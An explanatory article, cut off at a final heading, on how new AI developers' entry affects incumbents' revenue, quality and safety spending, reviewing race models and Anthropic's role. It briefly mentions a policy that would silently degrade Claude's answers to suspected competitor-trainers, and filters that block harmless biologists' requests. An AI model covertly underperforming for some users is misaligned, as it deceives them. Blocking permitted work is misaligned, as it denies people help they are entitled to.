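# How competitor entry affects incumbent AI developers' revenue, product quality and safety investment

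## What entry is and how its effect on an incumbent is measured

In economics, entry is the arrival of a new seller in a market where other firms already sell. It usually lowers prices and takes some sales from existing firms, and it can push those firms to improve their products or to make them less carefully.

Many new developers have entered the market for artificial intelligence. Its main product is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Developers sell access by subscription, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They charge for API use by the token (a word or part of one). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of model creators on OpenRouter, a marketplace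 that offers software makers hundreds of models through a single connection, rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. AI models can also harm people who never bought them, so the effect of entry on safety matters to more people than its effect on prices does.

### Incumbents and entrants

An incumbent is a developer already selling AI models or products when a rival enters. The rival may be a new company, such as Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. It may also be an established firm moving in from another business, such as Google, which had a search engine and a cloud computing business long before it sold access to language models. Or the rival may publish its model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its models (the trained numbers that determine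 how a model responds), so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Measured by number of developers, these open-weight models account for nearly all recent entry. Of the 85 creators that Demirer and colleagues counted, 75 offered open models, while the number selling closed ones had stayed at 10 since April 2025.

An entrant can later become an incumbent. Anthropic entered a market that OpenAI led, and by January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic was an incumbent too.

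The kind of entrant also affects what an analyst can measure. Google and Amazon rent out the computers on which other developers' models run, so their own model sales are only part of what they earn from AI. Any firm with enough chips can sell access to DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek's own income is a poor guide to how much business those models take from others. An entrant may also train a smaller model on the outputs of the incumbent's larger one, a technique known as distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses this case and finds that users can end up with better models, though the incumbent can sometimes drive the copier out of the market.

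### Taking sales and adding them

Some of an entrant's sales are to customers who would otherwise have bought from an incumbent. Economists call these sales business stealing, without implying wrongdoing. The rest are market expansion, sales that no firm would have made without the entrant. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) defines the business-stealing effect as the fall in each firm's sales as the number of firms grows.

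The displacement rate is the revenue incumbents lose, compared with a world without the entrant, per dollar the entrant earns. At a rate of 0, all of the entrant's revenue adds to the industry's total, and at a rate of 1 the total is unchanged. Above 1, the total shrinks because incumbents lose more than the entrant earns. The rate can also fall below 0 if the entrant's publicity sends customers to incumbents.

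Researchers on piracy use the same term but count copies instead of dollars. Herz and Kiljanski (2016), in *Movie Piracy and Displaced Sales in Europe*, surveyed almost 30,000 people in six countries and estimated that one unpaid viewing of a film displaces roughly 0.4 paid ones. An unpaid viewing by someone who would never have paid the market price displaces none. Counting units is better for an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, because the entrant earns no revenue to divide by.

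A related measure is the diversion ratio, the share of one product's customers who would choose a given rival product if theirs disappeared. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, distinguish this from the version in pricing theory, which counts only the customers who leave after a small price rise. The two can differ a good deal. In a well-known car-market dataset, the disappearance version understated by around 30% how many buyers would leave the market altogether.

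Customers can use several competing products at the same time, which is called multihoming. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found multihoming in all four popular apps it examined. Two of these were coding assistants, whose users split their work mainly between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A count of customers would miss this kind of loss, because a firm that moves half its work to an entrant is still the incumbent's customer. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Microsoft's cloud service rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms kept over 90% of their usage on one model. Nearly all the widely used models there came from OpenAI, so many of these firms may not have been using a rival's model at all.

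How much business an entrant takes from an incumbent depends heavily on how their products differ. Products are vertically differentiated if every buyer would choose the better one at the same price. They are horizontally differentiated if buyers would choose different ones at the same price. AI models differ in both ways. Newer models beat older ones on almost every test, yet Demirer and colleagues found no single model leading across programming, marketing, translation and the other uses they tracked. This pattern seems to have lasted. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that the top of the rankings was increasingly crowded while developers kept their own areas of strength.

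### An example with two sellers

Suppose one developer sells subscriptions and can sell Q of them at a price of P = 12 − Q dollars each. For simplicity, suppose also that serving a customer costs nothing, although in reality it costs computing power. Revenue is (12 − Q) × Q, which is highest at Q = 6, so the developer sells 6 subscriptions at $6 each and earns $36.

Now a rival enters with an identical product, and each firm chooses how much to sell given what the other sells. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the rival sells q units, the incumbent's best quantity is (12 − q)/2, and the same rule holds for the rival. Both firms follow this rule only when each sells 4 units. The price drops to $4 and each firm earns $16.

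Total sales have gone from 6 to 8, so 2 of the entrant's 4 units are new sales and 2 are sales the incumbent used to make. In units, the entrant's sales are half expansion and half business stealing. But the incumbent has lost $20 while the entrant earned $16, a displacement rate of 1.25. The two lost sales, at the old price of $6, account for $12 of the loss. The other $8 comes from the incumbent's four remaining customers, who each now pay $2 less, and is missed by a measure that counts only where the entrant's customers came from.

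The diversion ratio in this market is 1. If the entrant left the market and the incumbent kept its price at $4, all four of the entrant's customers would switch to the incumbent, since the products are identical. Without a competitor, though, the incumbent would raise its price back to $6, and two of the four would stop buying. The figures of 0.5, 1 and 1.25 are therefore all correct for the same market.

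The two firms together earn more if buyers see their products as only partly interchangeable. If each unit the rival sells lowers the incumbent's price by 50 cents instead of a dollar, and vice versa, each firm sells 4.8 units at $4.80 and earns about $23. The incumbent loses about $13, and the displacement rate falls to 0.56. Horizontal differentiation therefore protects incumbents, while price competition hurts them. If firms with identical products undercut each other on price instead of choosing quantities, the price falls to cost, and the incumbent loses its entire $36 while the rival earns nothing.

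Buyers in the original example gain from entry because they get more subscriptions at a lower price. Mankiw and Whinston showed that entry can still leave society as a whole worse off. The second firm's entry raises the total value of subscriptions to buyers by only $10, yet the firm earns $16, because part of its income is business it took from the first firm. If setting up costs it $13, it will enter, and society will be $3 worse off. They also showed that variety has the opposite effect, since an entrant with a distinct product gives buyers benefits that it cannot fully charge for.

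### Growth after entry

The example so far assumes constant demand, but demand for AI has grown. Suppose demand triples when the rival enters, so that P = 12 − Q/3. Prices are the same as in the original example, and quantities triple.

| Market | Sellers | Price | Incumbent's revenue | Entrant's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | $6 | $36 | none |
| Original | 2 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| Tripled | 1 | $6 | $108 | none |
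| Tripled | 2 | $4 | $48 | $48 |

An incumbent can lose revenue to a competitor even while its revenue grows. The incumbent's revenue rose from $36 to $48 in the period when the competitor entered, but it would have reached $108 without the competitor. The incumbent therefore lost $60, and the displacement rate is still 1.25.

A before-and-after comparison measures the incumbent against its own past, but the displacement rate requires a comparison with what would have happened without the entrant, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to construct one. The French courts of appeal's *Which economic methods should be used to assess damage?* (2024), a fact sheet on quantifying commercial losses, gives an example with cheese. A cartel of gruyère makers breaks up just as a new pricing law takes effect, and the price of gruyère falls 10%.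 Over the same period, the law lowers the price of camembert, which had no cartel, by 6%. The end of the cartel therefore accounts for the other 4 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other in this way is called the difference-in-differences method. Applying it to the incumbent above requires a second market that also tripled but had no entrant. Revenue there would have risen by $72 while the incumbent's rose by $12, and the difference is the missing $60.

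The method's reliability depends on finding a similar market that the entrant did not enter. Such markets are rare in AI because a new model usually reaches customers in most countries and most lines of work within days.

A harder problem is that the figure of $108 assumes demand would have tripled anyway. If the rival caused the growth, say by drawing press attention to a product few people had heard of, the incumbent would have stayed at $36 without it. In that case the incumbent has gained $12 from the rival's entry, and the displacement rate is −0.25. The same accounts fit rates of 1.25 and −0.25, so choosing between them requires an argument about why the market grew.

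*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that usage of both open-weight and closed models grew after DeepSeek released R1. That growth is equally consistent with R1 having done incumbents no harm and with R1 having taken a large share of a fast-growing market. Fradkin looked at daily usage on OpenRouter around the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, saw no drop in comparable models, and interpreted this as market expansion. The lack of a sudden drop is decent evidence that few users switched on the day of release. But the platform's total traffic rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day between January and April of that year, so a rival model whose usage held steady was losing share. The usage data can't show whether that model would have grown without Gemini, and Fradkin is open about how many assumptions the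 method needs. Demirer and colleagues point out that the ideal experiment would give a random selection of users access to the new model and withhold it from the rest.

Revenue figures need some care because AI companies mostly announce annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $2.5 billion last month has an annualized revenue of $30 billion, whether or not it has ever earned that much in twelve months.

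### Quality and safety

Quality is whatever makes a product more useful to its buyer, such as a coding assistant's ability to finish more of the tasks it is given. The counterfactual problem is just as bad for quality. The median score of newly released models on a composite of benchmark tests rose from about 0.1 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared in late 2022 to over 0.4 by the end of 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Incumbents' models improved throughout, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to every entrant improvements that would have happened anyway.

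Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer spends making a model less likely to cause harm. Time counts because a developer that holds back a finished model for another month of testing gives up a month of sales.

It matters whom a safety investment protects. Product safety protects the customer. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to answer its email can take its business elsewhere if the agent leaks its files. External safety protects people outside the sale, such as the potential victims of a biological weapon that a model refuses to help build. The customer whose request is refused will not pay extra for the refusal. Developers often report both kinds simply as safety, which makes it easy to mistake spending on one for spending on the other.

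An entrant's effect on incumbents can be measured in their revenue, product quality and safety investment. These effects are hard to separate because revenue pays for both research and safety. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could fund future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Entry can also weaken the incentive to invest. In the model in *Power Couple?* (2026), a second developer shrinks the market available to each firm and lowers the return on making models more capable.

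Suppose the incumbent in the tripled market always spends a tenth of its revenue on safety. Its safety budget rises from $3.60 to $4.80 after the rival enters, but it would have risen to $10.80 without the rival. If the entrant spends the same share, it adds another $4.80, leaving the industry's total $1.20 below what a single seller would have spent. Investors can cover such a gap for a while (Anthropic raised $65 billion shortly before it filed to go public in 2026), so a safety budget need not closely follow revenue each year. The weakest assumption here is that the share stays fixed at a tenth. In race models, a rival's arrival lowers the share, while other economists expect customers and governments to push it up.

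## The view that entry starts a race and cuts safety

A developer that spends a tenth of its revenue on safety while it has the market to itself may not keep doing so once a rival arrives, because the rival can get ahead during each month of testing. If the rival reasons the same way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts precautions because the other does or might, and both end up with less safety than they would have agreed on together. People who worry about this race are mostly concerned with external safety, because customers don't reward it.

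The case for this view rests on models more than on data, and each model gets its race from somewhat different assumptions.

### One prize and a choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

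A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner expects a payoff of s and a losing team expects (1 − e)s.

A team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it picks complete safety. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains ε × es/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the probability of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams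 keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or they stay at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1. It also covers the case where every team knows every capability.

| Teams | Risk of disaster, e = 1, capabilities unknown | e = 1, capabilities public | e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | e = 0.5, capabilities public |
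|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

These results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The first rival usually adds the most risk, and each later one adds less than the one before. Less enmity between rivals lowers the risk in every case. Public information raises it, which the paper calls surprising.

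When capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut safety enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s and leads the runner-up in capability by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures how much a team minds a rival winning. The runner-up gives up once s is Δ/e or lower, so the leader picks Δ/e. Extra teams shrink the average lead, which lowers the leader's safety. When μ, the maximum capability, is 1, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five.

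Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster in one case, when each team knows only its own capability, and then only where the risk is already small. Weak teams take more risks with safety because strong ones have less need to, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. At μ = 1, where cutting safety matters far more to the result, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

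Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how firms could lower enmity by pledging in advance to donate part of any enormous AI profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the pledge covers half the prize, and every firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whichever firm donates it. The winner then ends up with the equivalent of 0.9 of the original prize and a loser with 0.4. The difference is 0.5 out of 0.9, so enmity has effectively dropped to 0.56. A leader with a gap of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3.

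### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

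As a simplified example, suppose the industry has 120 units of computing power. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the computing power the industry uses for speed, the chance that its AI is safe is the fraction of its own computing power that it uses for safety, and a firm that loses gets nothing. One firm holding all 120 units needs only a token amount of speed. Two firms with 60 units each will both use 20 for speed, or 40 in total. Three firms with 40 each will use 16, or 48 in total, and five firms will use a little over 53 in total. The total used for speed rises even though the industry has no more computing power than before, because a firm's extra speed now takes winning chances from other firms, whereas a firm that owned the whole pool would be taking them from itself.

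Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, safety is so low that the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a safe outcome is 40%. Winning is then worth 4 − 6 = −2 on average, but a firm that drops out while others carry on expects −6.

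In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above that size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power can therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have room for both safety and new capability. Credible commitments to go slowly also help in the model, since rivals should respond by slowing down too, and so does a cautious public project. Such a project would itself be an entrant, so even in a race model, whether entry reduces safety depends on what the entrant is trying to do.

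The assumption of a fixed pool of resources calls for the most caution here. Entrants usually bring their own investors and chips, so the industry's total resources grow. A fixed pool better describes the supply of top researchers. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI to start their company.

### Adding labs that bring their own computing power

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the opposite case, in which each added lab has its own computing power and technology. The labs pass through a dangerous period that starts with a model able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the labs also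 spend longer at each dangerous level.

Three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and get through in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06%. They would then get through in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose 50%. The model produces the 69-month figure and explains why it differs so much from the 18 months.

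In that account, a lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Under the common rule, a 0.25% cut in cumulative hazard is enough, because the labs lose only a month's discounting of future profits. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3%, about 33 times as much, for two reasons. First, a lab's research endangers all three labs, but each lab counts only its own third of the harm. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the required cut to 0.75%. Second, arriving a month later improves rivals' odds of winning the commercial prize, which adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points. In the calibration, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time without the lead.

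Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, and the average over both orders is 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

Adding labs makes each one race harder:

| Labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
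|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When a new lab enters, each existing lab has one more rival to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller fraction of the shared danger. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, because the prize is split among more of them. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

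Gan's results are about speed, and they can't show whether entry cuts safety budgets, because every lab in the model spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety, leaving at most 95% for research. Revenue from customers doesn't enter the payoff either, so a lab can stop serving customers and lose nothing, whereas a real developer that did this would soon run out of money. Gan points out that, for the same reason, labs that could choose their safety share would move computing power from customers to safety. A bigger safety budget can also fail to stop the race, and even speed it up. When every lab has to spend 25% on safety, racing labs raise research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

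In Gan's calibrated model, a single lab's restraint also helps less than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest. If one lab drops to the common-rule share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a binding rule would deliver. That is still a fair reduction, though the lab that holds back is worse off. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has argued instead that holding back alone would help nobody if other labs kept going.

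Open publication does much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would push all of them toward the same danger. Labs would therefore slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Open-weight entrants such as DeepSeek fall well short of this because they publish with a delay and their closed rivals don't publish at all.

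### How well the assumptions hold

None of these numbers come from developers' safety spending, and laboratory experiments on races are about the closest anyone has come to testing the models. Readers can still judge the models by whether their assumptions resemble the AI industry.

One assumption of the race view is that being first brings a decisive prize. Gan's results are very sensitive to this. If a head start counts for half as much, racing labs put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public information is more dangerous than private information also holds only in a highly decisive race. The present market doesn't look like such a race, since no single model leads in every use and many customers use several. People who hold the race view can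 answer that the prize comes later, when AI systems are good enough to speed up their own development and a small lead might become permanent. Much of their argument depends on this claim, which nobody can check in advance.

Simple models also exaggerate the pressure to cut safety by assuming that whichever player puts more into capability wins outright. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, starts from such a game, in which each player always wants to outspend the other slightly. If the odds shift smoothly instead, more safety is worth it whenever the proportional gain in safety exceeds the proportional loss in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of value lost if the rival wins. For example, if more safety would lower a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, a 10% proportional loss, and the firm values a rival's success at 60% of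 its own, it needs a 4% proportional gain in safety. Raising the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to a little over 83% would be enough.

The models also assume that safety work slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, objected that an AI needs some safety to work in the real world, so developers have a reason to provide at least that much. This objection holds for product safety but applies much less to external safety.

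Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let the speed gained by skipping safety vary. Players in a simulated population race in pairs and gradually imitate whoever earns more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Two unsafe players share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 − p, so unsafe play is better for the group if s(1 − p) is above 1. At s = 1.5, that requires p to be below 33%. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads whenever p is below 78%. There is a race to the bottom that regulation could fix only when p is between 33% and 78%. Above that range the players are careful anyway, and below it regulation would make them worse off.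 (Welfare here counts only the players, so harm to bystanders could change this.) Han and colleagues also find that safe play takes over when the final prize is so distant that ordinary earnings along the way matter more, so the outcome again depends on how decisive the prize is.

Whether the risk of a shared disaster makes firms careful depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a misaligned AGI that inflicts the same loss on the firm that deployed it and on its rival. A firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway suffers the loss either way, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. Only a penalty on the firm that caused the disaster, such as legal liability, would change that decision. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, argues that this result is not general. If a losing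 firm's AI can also cause a disaster, joining the race adds a second source of danger, and a pause by both firms can be the only equilibrium.

The models by Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Gan and their co-authors also have firms choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms keep pace with it, but if either gets ahead, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

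If the hazard is constant once a firm has passed the safety line, whether firms race depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both keep pace. Below it, the firms race and no agreement to keep pace can last. The second is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. It is larger because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down. Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, even though both would be better off pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium above 1.

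Shared danger can restrain a race if it is high enough and the firms can see each other. If firms can hide their strongest models until release, one can race in secret and build a lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. Transparency helps in this model because firms can use what they learn about a rival to catch cheating and respond. It hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where firms can use that information only to decide how much risk to take. In their other paper on the subject, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

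Leaders of the largest developers have recently spoken as if their firms were in the middle range. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the frontier so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may sincerely want common rules because rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics say government intervention would mainly protect incumbents from entrants, and the leaders' statements are consistent with either motive.

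### Anthropic as an entrant

Anthropic, whose founders said they would put safety first, is an awkward case for the race view. Some critics within the AI safety community call them "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and three other future Anthropic founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how models improve with more data, computing power and size. The critics think the paper showed every rival where to invest.

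Critics complain that Anthropic entered the field for the sake of safety but became one more competitor whose releases the others had to match. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back from the public, saying that it didn't want to speed up the field. A year later, a leaked investor presentation described plans to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. In July 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, when ChatGPT's limit was about 33,000, and in October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release an agent that operated a computer by itself.

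The usual reply is that other companies would have entered anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, and had far more money than Anthropic. By the time Claude went on sale in 2023, ChatGPT had already set off an emergency response at Google and a wave of investment in China. Critics answer that none of this was inevitable. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Google's leaders didn't act on a proposal to pool their computing power into one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. She concludes that no company other than OpenAI would have spent so heavily on scale so early.

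Hao's evidence is the strongest the critics have, but most of it concerns what Anthropic's founders did while they worked for OpenAI, and little of it concerns what changed when they left and set up a competitor. The critics' evidence for that change is the sequence of Anthropic's releases, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how fast OpenAI would have moved without Claude. If the founders hadn't started Anthropic, they would presumably have gone on building models somewhere, quite possibly at OpenAI.

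The effect of one more entrant also depends on how many other labs there would have been. In Gan's calibration, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, while a fifth lab adds nothing because the first four are already going as fast as they can. If Google, Meta and Musk's xAI would all have reached the frontier anyway, Anthropic added little to the speed of the race. If only OpenAI and Google would have reached it, there is much more reason to blame Anthropic, unless its example also made those two more careful, as its leaders hoped when they spoke of a race to the top.

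## The view that entry disciplines incumbents and can raise safety

Competition economists see entry as a check on incumbents, because a monopolist's customers have to accept whatever it sells. They would not expect a monopolist to choose complete safety, as a team with no rivals does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic's leaders also think entry can make incumbents more careful, but their argument depends less on customers and more on the example a careful entrant sets.

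### Customers with somewhere else to go

In April 2024, Sarah Cardell, the head of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warned that the growing presence of a few large technology firms in AI models could leave buyers with less choice, lower quality and higher prices, according to ITPro's *UK competition watchdog says it has “very real concerns” over big tech* (2024). The CMA treats competition and safety as compatible. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reports that its principles for the market call for a lasting variety of models and for developers to inform customers about risks and answer for what their models produce.

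So far the market's behaviour has been roughly consistent with this view. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Its quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between those dates. The number of developers selling a model that no rival could beat at the same price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months.

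These comparisons are with past prices, though, which would have fallen somewhat without any entrants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs would have dropped by about 96% over the 27 months in which prices fell by 80%. The two figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show that profit margins widened, but they do show that prices could have fallen this much without pressure from rivals. A customer's total bill may not fall, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products did.

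The argument extends to safety when customers bear the risk. Suppose an incumbent's coding agent sometimes deletes files, the affected customers pay a total of $100 million a year, and a fix would cost $10 million. If their only alternative is to give up on AI, perhaps 5% leave, and the incumbent saves money by doing nothing. If an entrant sells a similar agent and 30% would switch to it, doing nothing costs $30 million, more than the fix. The forum post *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes OpenAI and Anthropic both struggling with untrustworthy behaviour that neither wanted in its models. Once one of them finds a fix, customers press the other to find one quickly.

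Customers push against precautions that protect other people rather than themselves. Anthropic blocks requests that might help someone build a biological weapon, and its filters also stop many harmless requests from biologists. In a public reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says that competitors sometimes use their looser rules as a selling point.

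Customers occasionally reward a firm for protecting people who aren't its customers. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic topped Apple's App Store download charts within days. But the app is free to download and the dispute was widely covered, so this is weak evidence that customers would keep paying for such a stand.

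Another version of the argument doesn't depend on customers. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), argues that safety comes from error correction. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he doubts that a handful of closed labs can offer the same scrutiny. He mentions an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski wants an open research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, but he doesn't explain how an open commons would keep it from such people.

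This view assumes that new competitors can keep entering the market, and the OECD isn't sure they can. In 2023, three companies held 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia held 90% of the market for AI chips. The OECD also warns that AI able to improve itself could give a few developers a lasting lead. People who fear an AI race think developers would be competing for the same kind of decisive advantage.

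### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest account of what he calls the race to the top. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, then relies on job candidates, customers and the press to make other developers want to adopt them. This is different from racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he sees his strategy as a way to counter it.

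A careful company lowers risk by building at the frontier only if others would build powerful AI even if that company didn't exist, being at the frontier gives it something it couldn't get from further back, and rivals copy what it does.

### Whether someone would build it anyway

If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic doesn't create the danger by building it and may reduce the danger by building it well. This is a replaceability argument, like the one people use to justify taking a job in a harmful industry because someone less scrupulous would otherwise take it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In the 2026 essay, he adds that a pause would be undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

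A developer can be replaceable and still make the technology arrive sooner. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company, and its example would cut that to 15%, but each year by which it speeds up the technology adds 4 percentage points because safety researchers have less time. The company then lowers the risk only if it speeds up the technology by less than 15 months. Amodei doesn't deny that timing matters, and writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

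An entrant might speed up an incumbent's releases even before it has a product to sell. Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months, which Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations had real commercial consequences. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion, one participant gives about a 30% chance that OpenAI employees heard about Claude anyway and that an impressive demonstration of it helped bring about ChatGPT. Another replies that Anthropic could have shown restraint and still have made OpenAI feel more pressure to release.

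### What the frontier gives a careful company and what it costs

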